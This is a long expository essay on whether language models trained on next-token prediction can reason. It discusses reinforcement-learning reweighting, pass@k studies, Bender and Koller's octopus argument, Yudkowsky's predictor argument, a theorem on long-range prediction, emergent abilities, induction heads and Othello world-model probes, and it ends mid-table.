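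Suppose a base model, asked for 17 × 24, gives the right answer (408) with probability 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2$, or 7.39, for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The optimum then gives the right answer with probability 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8), or 0.65. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor for a right answer is 148 and the probability rises to 0.97. Equally rewarded answers keep their old proportions, so if the base model wrote "The answer is 408" three times as often as a bare "408", the optimum does too. The case for calling the result a reweighted language model is that it only rescales the base model's probabilities according to reward.

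Other people call it a policy, which is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. An example at the level of single tokens shows why. Suppose the base model answers immediately with a number 80 percent of the time and is then right one time in ten, while it starts with "Let's work through it" 20 percent of the time and is then right six times in ten. The overall chance of a right answer is 0.2 again. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum raises the probability of starting with "Let's work through it" from 0.2 to 0.59, although the opening itself earns no reward. The probability of "Let's" now depends on how likely it is to lead to a right answer, so it no longer estimates how often the word comes next in ordinary text. Both descriptions are accurate, and they describe the same distribution.

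The formula puts no practical limit on how much reweighting can change an answer's probability. At $\beta = 0.05$, a right answer with a base probability of one in a million ends up at 0.998. Only an answer with a probability of exactly zero can't be raised, and a softmax never produces an exact zero, apart from rounding. In that literal sense, every possible text is already "in" the base model, including proofs nobody has found, so saying that an answer is "in" the base model means little without specifying how many tries the model gets.

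Actual training also falls short of the optimum, because the model has to produce a right answer before the reward can favour it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some training runs also omit the penalty, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did when they compared six algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With $\beta = 0$, all mixtures of right answers score equally, so the objective no longer favours keeping the base model's proportions.

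### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues started the main empirical dispute. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a problem that it gets right only 1 percent of the time counts as solved with a probability of 92 percent when it has 256 tries. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH, as well as on MATH-500. All figures are percentages.

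| Training with GRPO | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-try accuracy nearly tripled on the new Omni-MATH problems, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five points. Training can cause both at once. If it raises the success rate on one problem from 40 to 90 percent and lowers it on another from 1 to 0.01 percent, average single-try accuracy more than doubles, but the model will rarely solve the second problem even in 256 tries. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once and the reinforcement-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had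 also solved.

With that many tries, some right answers are bound to be lucky. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five out of six. They may have been lenient. One solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right answer because the two errors cancel. Still, they saw the same crossover on programming tasks, where guessing hardly helps because a program must pass every test.

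Liu and colleagues answered in 2025 with ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning. They claim that the trained model can solve some problems that the base model fails even after extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that their gains were sustained on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones but plateaued elsewhere.

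A later version, ProRL v2, proved a weak counterexample in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Every such test limits the length of an answer, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing scores zero. Yang therefore split each gain into finishing in time, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight tries. On physics problems, at the length limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain came from finishing in time. Across all 20 models, newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the reinforcement-trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5 percent) held up under resampling or a reading of the solution. All 20 models started from ones that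 already wrote long chains of reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on a raw base model.

Wang and colleagues did study raw base models, and they found a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. Without changing any weights, they made Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained with reinforcement learning. When they then ran reinforcement learning themselves, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models' predictions differed mostly on the first two tokens. Much as in the "Let's work through it" example, the reward changed the choice of opening and left most of the continuation alone.

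The effect of starting an answer with "Okay" came from next-token training. The word opened 83 percent of the synthetic worked solutions in the data for a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model, it scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500 with answers that started with "Chicken". A model trained on the unedited sample scored 2.4 percent with the same opening, which led it to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. At least for mathematics, this is strong evidence against Piper's view that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes after pretraining.

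### Where reinforcement learning goes further

Mathematics may be a poor place to look for new abilities, because the web is full of it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@128, the share of problems solved within 128 tries, only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. The stage of training matters too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to unfinished base models let them solve more school arithmetic problems within 32 tries, but when supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

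With an ordinary model, nobody can be sure that a strategy was missing from the pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented string-rewriting rules and pretraining a transformer on single steps only. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The task was to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and a step-by-step solution to the harder problems didn't fit within that limit. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 tries.

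It did this with shortcuts that never appeared as single steps in the pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled, because it copied every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones, while GRPO also made steps that were common in failures less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. The components of each shortcut were present before reinforcement learning, but a solution that went from appearing less than once in a thousand tries to appearing in most groups of sixteen is, for practical purposes, a new ability.

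Evidence from models that use tools supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 tries per question, the starting model solved 77 and the reinforcement-trained one solved 81. It gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains 11 percent of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. A copy of the model that learned from expert demonstrations on the same training problems solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed one that it solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search model's best score in two tries after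 reinforcement learning was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. That is a large gain, though in the tests by Yue and colleagues the base models often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up.

Cai and colleagues widened the range in mathematics as well. They picked 20 problems near or just past the edge of what a model could solve in 256 tries, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain must come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model widens the range of problems a smaller one can solve.

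Piper's reader was therefore right that later training shifts a distribution, but "only" understates a shift that makes a model find, most of the time, a solution it had practically never found before. These experiments used small or medium-sized open models, so it is unknown how often this happens in the largest commercial models.

### Traces of the first objective

If a tuned model is roughly its base model multiplied by a reward, the base model's probabilities should still affect its answers. At $\beta = 0.2$, the same reward raises a right answer with a base probability of 0.2 to 0.97, but raises one with a base probability of 0.001 to only 0.13. The tuned model would still do worse where the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.

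*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from the next-token objective that models would do better when the correct output is a probable string, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, and tests on the models of the time confirmed this. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message, yet o1 got 92 percent right when the decoded text was a very likely sentence and 47 percent when it was very unlikely. It also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones.

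o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models had. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly (99.9 percent, against 100 percent for first letters), although it used far more tokens to do so. But on harder messages, those of medium or low probability, it decoded a shift cipher of 13 places, which is common on the internet, more accurately than one of 12.

These results fit the picture of a reweighted base model, but they don't establish it. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could influence its answers as it writes each chain of reasoning, and also if it chooses among several chains in a way that favours plausible-looking answers. The o1 preview also dates from September 2024, and developers have done much more reinforcement learning since, so the gap between 47 and 92 percent may be much smaller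 in current models.

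## The argument from the training objective to the limits of the system

The o1 results are about degree: the prediction objective still affects how often a model gets an answer right. A bolder argument uses the objective to set an absolute limit on what a model can do. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The model's only training was to predict text.
2. A system does only what its training was for.
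3. Predicting text takes only statistics about form, meaning which words and symbols occur with which others.
4. So the model doesn't understand or reason.

In conversation, people tend to give only the first and last lines of the argument ("it's only predicting the next word") and leave out the middle two, which provide most of its support. The logic also has a small gap. Even if statistics about form were enough for prediction, a network might have learned more than it needed, just as a student who could have passed an exam by guessing may still know the subject. A defender can fairly answer that training rewards only lower loss, so there is no reason to expect anything extra. The argument then depends on whether its premises are true.

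### Training on prediction alone

A base model is trained only to predict text, but nearly every chatbot is also trained on ratings and rewards. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that predicting text can't teach a system what the text means, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define a "language model" as a system trained only to predict strings. They exempt systems that also learn from, say, reading-comprehension tests, because the answers carry information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. Chatbots arguably qualify for the same exemption because they learn from human ratings and checked answers.

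A defender of the premise can reply that ratings are only information about which texts people approve of, and so are still facts about text. That reply seems implausible when the reward comes from running code. In either case, the argument must account for base models, which fit the premise exactly. Qwen3-14B solved 72 percent of a standard set of mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, so such a model can already do something that looks like reasoning.

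### What training selects for and what a system does

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London has carefully defended the idea that a model's basic operation should govern how people talk about it. In an earlier paper he advised them to remember that the model works by predicting the next token. Suppose a user asks which country lies south of Rwanda and the model answers "Burundi". According to Shanahan, the user has really asked which words are likely to follow that question, given the statistics of public text. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, because the bare network can't check a sentence against anything outside the text.

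Some readers took Shanahan to mean that large language models are nothing more than sequence predictors. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). When he wrote that a bare model doesn't really know anything, he was using "language model" in the strict sense of a function from tokens to probabilities. He also considered increasingly sophisticated systems built around such a function, and thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as the systems become more sophisticated. His advice is therefore about how to use words, and it is good advice for anyone tempted to assume that a fluent answer has been checked, but it doesn't tell us what the network can or can't compute.

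Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the step from a system's training objective to its limits the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes that it can't have some higher-level ability. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. They allow that the argument is valid if the critic also shows that a system fitting the low-level description can't have the ability.

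A critic can sometimes show that a system's design prevents it from doing something. A transformer with no layers between embedding and unembedding has access only to the current token, so training cannot teach it to make a verb agree with a subject five words back. The description "it predicts the next token" rules out far less, because it describes only the output and places almost no restriction on how the model computes it.

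In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes a similar point with a scheme from David Marr, who studied human vision. Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries the procedure out. Two adding machines may solve the same problem by different procedures, one carrying digits and the other counting up by ones, and either could be made of gears or transistors. For a language model, Kelly argues, we know the problem (predict the next token) and the machinery (matrix multiplication on parallel hardware) but much less about the procedure. Whether the model reasons is a question about the procedure. He compares describing the model as "pattern matching" to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where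 it does.

Kelly still accepts that the training objective explains some behaviour, including a preference for probable continuations over accurate ones and poor results on rare tasks. The o1 preview's trouble with ciphers that decode to unlikely sentences fits this. But his top level is a little too simple for chatbots, because after reward training "predict the next token" no longer fully describes the problem they were trained to solve.

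In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander disputes the same premise by comparing AI training with the two nested processes that shape people, evolution and learning. Evolution shaped the human genome, but a genome can't contain what varies between individuals and cultures, such as the words of a native language or a mother's face. It also has too little room to be worth using for much that it could in theory store, such as how to walk. So evolution produced ways of learning instead. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most powerful of these is for the brain to keep predicting its next sensory input and correct itself when it is wrong. In Alexander's comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. A child learns to add partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but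 an adult doing a sum isn't thinking about what the teacher will say.

The comparison has limits. Alexander himself says that predictive coding is a close but inexact match for next-token prediction. He also admits that his simplest analogy, which likens calling an AI a mere predictor to calling people mere survival-and-reproduction machines, pairs evolution with the wrong process on the AI side. Evolution doesn't set a person's synapses, whereas training adjusts every weight directly, so a network has less freedom to depart from its objective. People can also act to change what they will sense next, while a training corpus stays the same whatever the model predicts. Neuroscientists also still debate predictive coding as a theory of the brain.

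Alexander's celibate monk is a counterexample to the claim that a system does only what its training was for, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The points above would matter a great deal if the comparison had to show that models think the way people do. Alexander also makes the further claim that the inside of an AI probably looks like a model of the world. That needs evidence from inside networks, and he offers one study, of how Claude predicts line breaks.

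Lin has a different objection, which works even if the network does nothing but predict. People use deployed systems, and the same network can be part of very different ones. In one test Lin cites, GPT-4's factual accuracy rose by between 32.6 and 49 percent when its prompts included retrieved documents. He also cites GeneGPT, which connects an OpenAI code model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The GPT-4 result is cleaner evidence because it compares a model with itself. Even if the network only copies knowledge from the documents, the system does something the network couldn't do alone, so the training objective is a poor guide to the system's limits.

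### The octopus and the parrots

The claim that prediction takes only the statistics of form is the hardest of the three to assess, and Bender and Koller's paper is mostly about a close relative of it. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or the things speakers use them to achieve:

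$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. Understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, involves an actual window. Bender and Koller argue that a system that receives only expressions cannot learn which $i$ belongs to which $e$.

They illustrate this with a story. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands, where they find telegraphs connected by an underwater cable and start typing messages to each other. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable and listens. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

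O can manage small talk, which only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks how B got on with it. O has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so O sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has nothing useful to say, and A would have noticed the deception if the bear hadn't eaten her first. When Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

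The story supports two easily confused claims. The first, that O never links words to things, follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. The second, that O's replies will eventually go wrong, is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be false even if O never learns what a coconut is. Bender and Koller accept something similar for translation. They say that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as programs trained on matched sentences, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But then we can no longer use a system's lack of understanding, in their sense, to predict what it will fail to do.

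They expect O to fail because people keep having new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, which is also why neural networks could replace tables of word counts. They add that the amount of text makes no difference, but the kind of text surely does. O heard two people chatting, while a web corpus includes climbing manuals, physics textbooks and advice on surviving bear attacks. A model could learn from these that a frayed rope may snap under a heavy load, without any link between the word "rope" and actual ropes.

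In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler or sample outputs, and then asked to run a program. They say the request is deliberately ridiculous, because the training data leave out what the task needs. Colleagues pointed out that real code contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

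This last condition seems wrong. Suppose a file defines a function that doubles a number, and a later test checks that it returns 14 for 7. A model lowers its loss by giving "14" a high probability, as it would for any other token in the file, and nobody has to mark which lines are tests. The statistics of form therefore include the results of calculations, and one way to predict those results is to learn to do the calculations.

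It isn't the only way, and Bender and Koller had good evidence that models took shortcuts. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument, until Niven and Kao added items that negated part of the originals. These removed the cues in the wording that had predicted the answers, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" also comes from Bender, in a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the paper's description of a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, and says that current models are surely more than that. As Lin points out, the paper was a broad critique of the scale of these models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text that passes for human writing. The stitching claim was one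 part of it, and most of those concerns would stand if that claim were false. Nor do they show that prediction training limits what a deployed system can do.

A more extreme version of stitching is pure lookup. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose builders had stored a sensible reply to everything a judge might ask. It would pass for an adult in conversation, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent. Millière and Buckner propose treating "it's only a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until evidence refutes it. Neural networks can memorise, since they have learned millions of randomly assigned labels.

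Millière and Buckner think the hypothesis fails for large language models. Part of their evidence comes from SCAN, an artificial task in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP). The test uses combinations that are missing from the training examples, so a stored list of replies doesn't help. Early networks did badly on SCAN and similar tests, but many transformer-based models have since reached good to perfect accuracy. Some of them needed design changes or extra training data, so these results show what transformers can learn, but not what ordinary text prediction teaches them.

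### Predicting an author and being one

Some critics draw the opposite conclusion from the training objective and argue that predicting text requires understanding, possibly more than the people who wrote the text had. Yudkowsky (2023), a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, made this case in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes together with their factors. Someone who picks 89 and 97 only has to multiply them to write "8633 = 89 × 97", but a predictor is given 8633 first and has to find the 89. Similarly, anyone can make a mistake, but it is hard to predict exactly which mistake a particular person will make. Some text also took its author hours to write, yet the model has to predict each word in one quick pass through its layers.

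Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Readers objected that this compares two vague things, since being a human has no obvious upper limit of difficulty either. In the discussion he confirmed a more modest reading, that human-level skill isn't enough to do the task perfectly, so nothing about the task guarantees that a system will stop improving at that level. This reading is correct, and it means that training on text written by people doesn't by itself prevent a model from surpassing them.

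However, a network of limited size may not learn everything its training task rewards. Suppose one document in a million contains a scrambled password followed by the original, and unscrambling it would lower the loss on that document by 100 bits. If documents average 1,000 tokens, learning to do this would lower the average loss by 100 divided by a billion, or 0.0000001 bits per token. Almost any improvement in grammar or general knowledge would lower it more. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers either, so his examples show that the task would keep rewarding better predictions, but not how good a model's predictions will get.

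The same question arises for a popular example in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. A transcript records a student's question to a physics professor, who thinks silently and then answers. If a model can predict a new answer of this kind the first time it appears, the argument goes, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That is plausible, but someone still has to show that a model can predict such answers. A model can also lower its loss on the transcript by learning simpler patterns, such as that professors begin with qualifications and that an answer about a pendulum will probably mention its length.

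The argument that prediction requires understanding is therefore most convincing for perfect prediction. An actual model has a fixed number of weights and a finite corpus, so the argument depends on whether shallow heuristics stop improving its predictions before it runs out of capacity. The meaning of "understanding" has also shifted, from Bender and Koller's link between words and intents to an ability to draw the right conclusions. A model could have much of that ability and little or no link between words and intents.

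### A theorem about longer passages

A mathematical result from December 2025 does apply to predictors of limited size. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether a model that predicts single tokens well must also write good passages of $k$ tokens. They imagine a checker $d$, which receives the opening of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, and outputs 1 or 0. It might output 1 whenever the tokens contain a mistake in arithmetic. The checker's advantage is how much more often, on average, it outputs 1 for the model's continuation than for the real one:

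$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\text{model's next } k \text{ tokens})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(\text{real next } k \text{ tokens})\big]$$

A model based on counts of three-word sequences would fail quickly, since a checker that looked at four or more words could easily tell its output from grammatical text.

Suppose some checker has an advantage of $\alpha$ against a model $q$. Then there is a better model, which makes the passages $s$ that the checker flags a little less likely:

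$$q'(s) = \frac{q(s)\, e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}}{Z}$$

This has the same form as the base model multiplied by a reward, but with a penalty instead. Cao and Vempala prove that applying this change to suitably spaced blocks of text lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token, and that a slightly larger network can compute the result. For an advantage of 0.1 over 10 tokens, the loss falls by at least 0.00025 per token in natural-logarithm units. So if a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by $\varepsilon^2/4k$ per token, no checker of the permitted size has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Minimising the loss therefore limits the advantage of every such checker, including those nobody has found or thought of.

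The loss can't go on falling forever, so such improvements run out. Cao and Vempala show that if one picks a network size at random from a large enough range and also trains the next size up, the smaller network will have the guarantee with a probability of at least 0.9. For checkers of size up to $\ell$, the required network size is of the order of

$$\frac{k^2(\ell + k)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

which doesn't depend on the length of the document. This is strong evidence against the idea that next-token training can capture only short-range patterns. If the worked calculations in the training text are correct and a small network can check them, a model with the lowest possible loss for its size will nearly always get them right too. If five percent of them are wrong, it will get about five percent wrong.

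The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, but not transformers. It requires weights that minimise the loss for a given size, whereas practical training only finds fairly good ones. The loss is averaged over the whole distribution of documents, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many sample documents a learner would need. The checker also starts from the opening of a real document, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover a model that continues from pages of its own writing.

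The other big gap is running time. The improved model in the proof goes through every possible passage of $k$ tokens, so its running time can grow exponentially with $k$. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, and their example is again a number followed by its prime factors. A small checker can multiply the factors and confirm that they are prime, so the theorem's network would have to factor the number. If factoring is hard, as is usually assumed, a next-token predictor with limited computing time fails once the numbers are large enough, although a program that chose the primes first could easily write such lines. So Yudkowsky's asymmetry between writing and predicting is real, and here it limits the predictor.

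The size bound rules out a Blockhead when passages are long enough. A Blockhead would need a stored entry for every possible passage, and the number of entries grows exponentially with $k$, while the network grows much more slowly. A network that meets the guarantee for such passages therefore has to calculate at least some of its answers, but the theorem does not show which calculations a trained network uses.

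## Abilities and internal models that emerge from prediction

Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out which calculations they use, and they often describe what they find as "emergent". Some use the word for an ability that nobody trained the model for directly, such as GPT-3's code-writing. Others use it for an ability that appears abruptly as models get larger. It can also mean that an ability depends on a new mechanism, a part of the learned computation that smaller or less trained networks lack.

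An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not the others. A model's skill at translation might grow smoothly with size even though nobody trained it to translate, and a sudden jump on a test might involve no new mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it still holds when the metric, test items and prompt are changed, and if a check of the mechanism supports it.

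### Sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) proposed the definition based on size in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, models score no better than chance up to some size and then do much better. Wei and colleagues also listed abilities that don't follow this pattern, including some that improve smoothly and some that get worse with size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers had only trained very large models, nobody could call any of their abilities emergent under this definition, though the abilities would still need explaining.

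Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might come from the scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability $p$, given the correct tokens before it, the whole answer is correct with probability $p^{10}$.

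| Probability of each right token | Loss per token, in bits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.68 bits per token but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.14 bits and adds 55 points. Someone who looked only at whole answers would think the ability had appeared near the end. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the 2022 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had already found that abrupt jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

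This explains many jumps well, but the jumps still matter. A ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model can become useful quite suddenly even if nothing inside it changed suddenly.

It doesn't explain every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With four options, it is 0.75 for an even spread and 0.12 for a prediction that gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the others. All three measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. Since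 this threshold is a loss rather than a number of parameters, a smaller network could in principle reach it with more training.

Chance also affects whether an ability emerges. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with hundreds of random seeds, which change things like the starting weights. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

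This can produce a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 0, and the chance of success at three successive model sizes is 20, 40 and 60 percent. The average score rises steadily from 18 to 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score goes from 0 to 0 to 90. Most published scaling curves show a single run at each size, so they are likely to show the jump and miss the steady rise.

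The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between runs. They also found a real minimum size. One-layer networks, however wide, never learned to add the longer numbers, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers.

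They got a similar result with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output matrix 80 times for each training mixture, then trained it on news mixed with MMLU questions. When 5 percent of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. Resetting a layer is a substitute for repeating pretraining that takes less compute, and the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Some of the loss thresholds on MMLU may also reflect the format more than knowledge of the subjects.

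### Induction heads

Researchers understand induction heads, which form abruptly during training, particularly well. These attention heads continue patterns from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just occurred again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in small transformers in 2021.

Suppose a story introduces someone called Quillon Marsh and later mentions "Quillon" again. If each name is one token, the prediction of "Marsh" works like this:

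1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" puts nearly all its attention weight on the position just before. At the position of "Marsh", it adds information about "Quillon" to the residual stream, so the vector there now encodes both the token and its predecessor.
2. In a later layer, the induction head multiplies that vector by its matrix $W_K$, which picks out the predecessor. The key at "Marsh" therefore encodes "Quillon".
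3. When "Quillon" occurs again, $W_Q$ turns its vector into a query that closely matches this key, and softmax gives most of the weight to the position of "Marsh".
4. $W_V$ and $W_O$ copy "Marsh" to the current position, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a high score for "Marsh".

This takes two layers of attention, because with only one, the key at "Marsh" would contain no information about the token before it. It works even for a name that never occurred in the training data, since the head uses a general procedure rather than a stored fact about Quillon.

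In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form within a short period early in training. During that period, the loss curve has a visible bump and the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Networks with a single attention layer showed no such change. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement was mostly correlational.

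The two heads probably form suddenly because each is of little use without the other. Copying the previous token doesn't help much until a later head uses the copy, and the later head has nothing to match until the copy exists. Once both are partly formed, improving either one lowers the loss. Induction heads are emergent in the sense that they are a new mechanism that nobody trained for directly, but they don't require a large model.

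### A board that was never in the data

An induction head works with patterns in the text itself, but a predictor may also come to represent whatever produced the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record lists only the squares where the players placed discs, so a reader must work out the colours from the whole game.

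Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-style network to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that start out occupied. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time after training on championship games and 0.01 percent after training on random ones, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, which cut out a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorisation can't explain the network's accuracy.

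They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and learn to predict something, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe can only form weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer, in percent.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
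|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

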